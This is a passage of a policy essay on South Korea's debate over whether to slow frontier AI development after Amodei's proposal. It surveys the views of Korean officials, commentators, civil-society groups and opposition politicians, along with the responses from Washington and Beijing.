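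These limits are easy to combine with Bae's policy because they do not restrict research, but for the same reason they do not address accidents inside a laboratory.

Two of the people Kim interviewed opposed slowing research for a different reason from Bae's. Yoo Chang-dong of KAIST thought it would be hard to slow research inside companies while other countries and companies continued. Shin Jeong-kyu of Lablup said "nobody will slow down". But he also said that building AI had made him certain it was dangerous, and that many developers and researchers now shared his alarm.

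Yoo and Shin based their objection on a prediction of what others would do, so it would be much weaker if governments found a way to make everyone slow down together. Kim Sung-hoon would still object, because he opposes a common slowdown even if it works. Bae has not said which side he would take in that case. People who agree with his conclusion today could therefore disagree about an enforceable agreement to slow down.

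### Suspicion of the American companies

Some Korean commentators doubted the motives of the companies that wanted to slow down. Two days before Bae's post, 이 reported the suspicion that a simultaneous slowdown would protect the leading companies' market position. The Korea Herald's *AI acceleration* (2026) noted that Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. But the editorial did not treat such interests as disproving the danger, and it concluded that the companies designing the rules "should not be the only ones writing them".

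The paper's editorial called Amodei's proposal worth taking seriously but said a global brake was unlikely to work, because there were too many developers and the incentives to continue were too strong. On Korea, it reached much the same conclusion as Bae's post, which was published the same day: "Slowing its own effort would turn caution into dependency." It called for the country to advance quickly and build safety into the process.

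The editorial went further than Bae on enforcement, arguing that voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to set enforceable expectations. It also argued that independent evaluators with the same access as employees, the first step of Amodei's plan, would be useful, and that countries should cooperate first on testing, incident reporting and verification. Bae could adopt all of this without dropping his opposition to a slowdown.

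Lee Kwang-suk, who writes the column "Silicon Utopia" for the weekly magazine Hankyoreh 21, gave the most hostile account of the companies' motives in 이광석 (2026), *인류 파멸이 정녕 걱정되면 당신들 AI 권력부터 나눠라* ("If you truly fear the ruin of humanity, share your AI power first"). He thinks it significant that the industry has admitted its race could end in disaster, but he separates the truth of that warning from the companies' motives for giving it.

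He considers marketing as one motive, in which a company frightens customers and then offers them its own safe product. He also describes a shelter that Altman has stocked with guns, gold and gas masks, and Musk's plan to escape to Mars. These examples weaken the marketing theory, because a man who prepares for a catastrophe at his own expense probably believes one could happen, even if he also profits from saying so.

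Another motive is profit. A company that slows down saves on training new models while still earning money from the old ones. The table uses invented figures.

| | Revenue | Cost of serving customers | Cost of training | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every company races | 100 | 35 | 55 | 10 |
| Every company halves its training | 100 | 35 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| One company halves its training and loses half its customers | 50 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 5 |

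A greedy company and a frightened one would both want everyone to slow down together, because neither can afford to do it alone. We therefore can't tell from the proposal which kind of company is making it. How the company uses the money it saves is better evidence. If it spends the 27.5 on safety research, its profit stays at 10, and an outside evaluator with access to the company could check whether it did.

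Lee Kwang-suk also suspects the leading companies of seeking an exemption from competition law so they can agree on rules among themselves and keep newcomers out. Amodei had acknowledged that some coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Lee Kwang-suk prefers binding law because a law that parliament debates and a public body enforces would be much harder to turn into a cartel than a private agreement.

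He wants governments to use existing controls rather than ask companies to slow down. In Korea, this could mean ending the grace period for fines under the AI Basic Act. He also wants governments to supervise how companies develop and own AI, and to make them disclose their training data and the essential contents of their models.

Disclosure can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on what a company discloses and to whom. A list of training data would help outsiders check for stolen or biased material. But if a model is good at breaking into computers, publishing its weights would give the same ability to anyone with enough hardware. Sharing power among more developers could also make the race between them closer. Giving inspectors access to the model while keeping its weights secret would avoid much of the danger, but ownership would stay as concentrated as before.

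Lee Kwang-suk is closer to Bae than to Amodei on the harms of AI. He complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from people who lose their jobs, from the electricity and water that data centres use, and from weapons that kill without human approval. Bae also named jobs and other familiar harms. But Lee Kwang-suk asks who should control the technology, a question that also applies to a Korean plan that gives one developer about 10,000 GPUs.

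### Who gets a say

Korean digital-rights groups were questioning the government's approach to AI before Bae wrote his post. Chang Yeo-kyeong, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, a research and education group in Seoul, argues that the government should treat AI policy as social policy as well as industrial policy. The argument appears in *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, an interview published by the German political foundation Heinrich Böll Stiftung. In late March, environmental, women's and digital-rights organisations formed a coalition, AI Civil Action, to respond to the government's plans.

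Chang says the science ministry excluded civil society from drafting the AI Basic Act. The Act provides for assessments of how AI affects basic rights, but she says the ministry did not consult the National Human Rights Commission and reviews the assessments privately with its own agencies.

Her clearest example of the drawbacks of speed is a special law on data centres. Data centres can greatly affect the local environment, yet she says only parliament's science and communications committee discussed the bill. The coalition learned of the bill after the committee had passed it. Campaigners hurried to submit their opinions, but the detailed review was already over, and parliament passed the bill within days.

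This is a problem for Bae's claim that Korea can speed up AI and its safeguards together. A government can test models faster by hiring more evaluators or buying more computers. But consultation is a safeguard that a ministry loses if it cuts the time short, because people need that time to read a bill, understand how it affects them and reply.

Chang gives another example from the government's AI action plan, which would put care robots in elderly people's homes. The plan would help the robotics industry and could postpone expensive moves into nursing homes. But she says the health and welfare ministry had little influence on it, and hardly anyone asked whether robots would improve care. A robot that reminds a patient to take medicine might improve care, but one that replaces the patient's only regular visitor might not, even if it saved public money.

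She also says that the government left unions out of discussions on AI and work. When Hyundai Motor Group announced plans for Atlas humanoid robots in its factories, workers raised concerns, and President Lee publicly criticised their union. Chang objects to the assumption that involving such groups slows industry down and makes it less competitive. Involving them probably slows some decisions, but workers may notice dangers that managers miss, and a company that ignores its workers may lose more time to a strike.

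According to Chang, the National AI Strategy Committee has very few representatives of citizens and workers, about 80% of its members are men, and the science ministry runs it almost entirely. She was criticising the committee as it was before Ha took over. The list of who sat on the October panel gives some support to her complaint about representation, although the Personal Information Protection Commission, which protects people's privacy, attended.

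### The opposition

In the autumn audit, the conservative People Power Party attacked the cost and planning of the frontier model. One of its members, Ahn Cheol-soo, had already made a broader case in a July interview with The Asia Business Daily (2026). Ahn is a former software entrepreneur who sponsored some of the bills that became the AI Basic Act.

Ahn starts from the same premise as Bae, that Korea is behind. He said that because Korea has much less talent and capital than the United States and China, the law should lean towards promoting industry rather than seek a mechanical balance with regulation. He argued that a latecomer with rules as strict as the leaders' would struggle to compete. Ahn therefore wanted less legal restraint than Bae did, and he wanted parliament to revise the Act at least once a year so that it did not hold back innovation.

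But Ahn drew the opposite conclusion about a Korean general-purpose model. He thought Korea could not realistically compete with the two leaders on such models and should not put all its resources into trying. Instead, he thought it should keep the core skills, use foreign and open-source models, and build specialised services in areas such as manufacturing and health care. He also thought the government focused too much on AI and too little on quantum computing and small nuclear reactors.

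Ahn cited personal computing as a precedent. Koreans used DOS and Windows, both developed abroad, to create the Hangul word processor, the web portals Naver and Daum, and V3, the antivirus program Ahn wrote. The comparison shows how a country can build successful companies on foreign technology, but it is weaker for security. A copy of Windows on a Korean computer kept working whatever Washington decided, whereas Korean organisations lost access to Mythos within days of receiving it.

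Ha said on 31 August, in what amounts to a reply, that Korea would not need to develop frontier AI if foreign open models were enough. But he expected the United States to restrict its strongest models more often as they became better at hacking, and he thought unequal access to AI would become a gap in almost every industry. Ahn's plan is better if Korean companies can keep getting good foreign models; otherwise Ha's is. Neither man estimated how likely a lasting cut-off is.

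Ahn wanted lighter regulation than Bae's slogan implies, and Lee Jeong-heon, from the governing Democratic Party, proposed making the Safety Institute independent. These politicians therefore do not split in the usual way, with the government favouring speed and the opposition wanting safety.

### Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. 최 (2026) reports in *AI 속도조절론에 트럼프 "유지"·오바마 "통제"* that Trump wanted to maintain the pace because of the contest with China, while former president Barack Obama and the Democrats called for controls. On 14 September, Trump wrote on his social network that the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and intelligent president, and that the country already had one. He called the safety concerns a "hoax" that would ruin the industry financially and give China an advantage, according to 박 (2026) in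 *트럼프 "AI, 추가 안전장치 불필요…대통령이 유일하게 통제"*.

Trump reached the same conclusion as Bae, although the United States leads in AI and South Korea follows. Bae had argued that a leader, unlike a follower, could adjust its speed. Trump thinks the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. If he is right, Bae's distinction between leaders and followers matters much less, because any country that slowed down alone would lose ground, and countries would differ only in how large a lead they have to lose.

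Washington's answer also makes Korea's position harder. With its June export control, Trump's government showed that it would limit who could use a dangerous model, but in September it refused to limit how fast companies could build one. If it continues both policies, the leading American companies will keep moving ahead, and Korea may sometimes be unable to use what they build. This is a stronger reason for Korea to have its own model than anything in the pacing proposal.

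China also rejected the warnings. The Korea Herald quotes Beijing as calling them "fearmongering", and Lee Kwang-suk reports that China's foreign ministry said such talk got in the way of international cooperation. In these replies China, like Trump, disputed the claim of danger, whereas Bae had accepted that there were risks to manage. China could also have used Bae's argument about followers, but did not.

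With both governments opposed, an agreement binding all the leading developers looked unlikely that autumn. This helped Bae in the short term, because Korea did not have to choose whether to join one. But the American companies could still slow down voluntarily, which would give Korea a chance to catch up whether or not it had supported them.

### Seoul's position since September

Korea's position hardened after Bae's post. At the October seminar, the National AI Strategy Committee proposed "speed responsibility" as the country's direction. According to the headline of 박's report on the seminar, there will be no speed control.

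President Lee had argued for speed before Amodei's essay. In June, 윤 (2026), in *[이재명 정부 1년]③'AI 3대 강국' 가시권 진입 성과...지속 가능한 생태계 구축은 과제*, quoted his warning that a country one day late in the age of AI falls a generation behind. Taken literally, this would rule out even a week's delay for safety tests. The Korea Times' *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity* (2026) reports that in July he told Korean residents of San Francisco he would turn the country from a follower into a global leader. If he succeeds, Korea will no longer be able to cite being behind as a reason not to slow down.

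He has not moved towards the pacing proposal in his later speeches. On 2 November he asked parliament for 21.3 trillion won for AI and three "megaprojects", which include semiconductors and physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026) reports that this was nearly twice the 2026 amount. It is also more than the roughly 16.5 trillion won the government had planned to spend on AI, presumably because it also covers chips.

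On 21 November President Lee toured a data centre under construction in the south-eastern city of Ulsan. "The whole world is competing right now, and speed is vital," he said in a video of the visit, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee says speed is vital in AI race* (2026). Chang says parliament passed the data centre law without consulting its environment committees.
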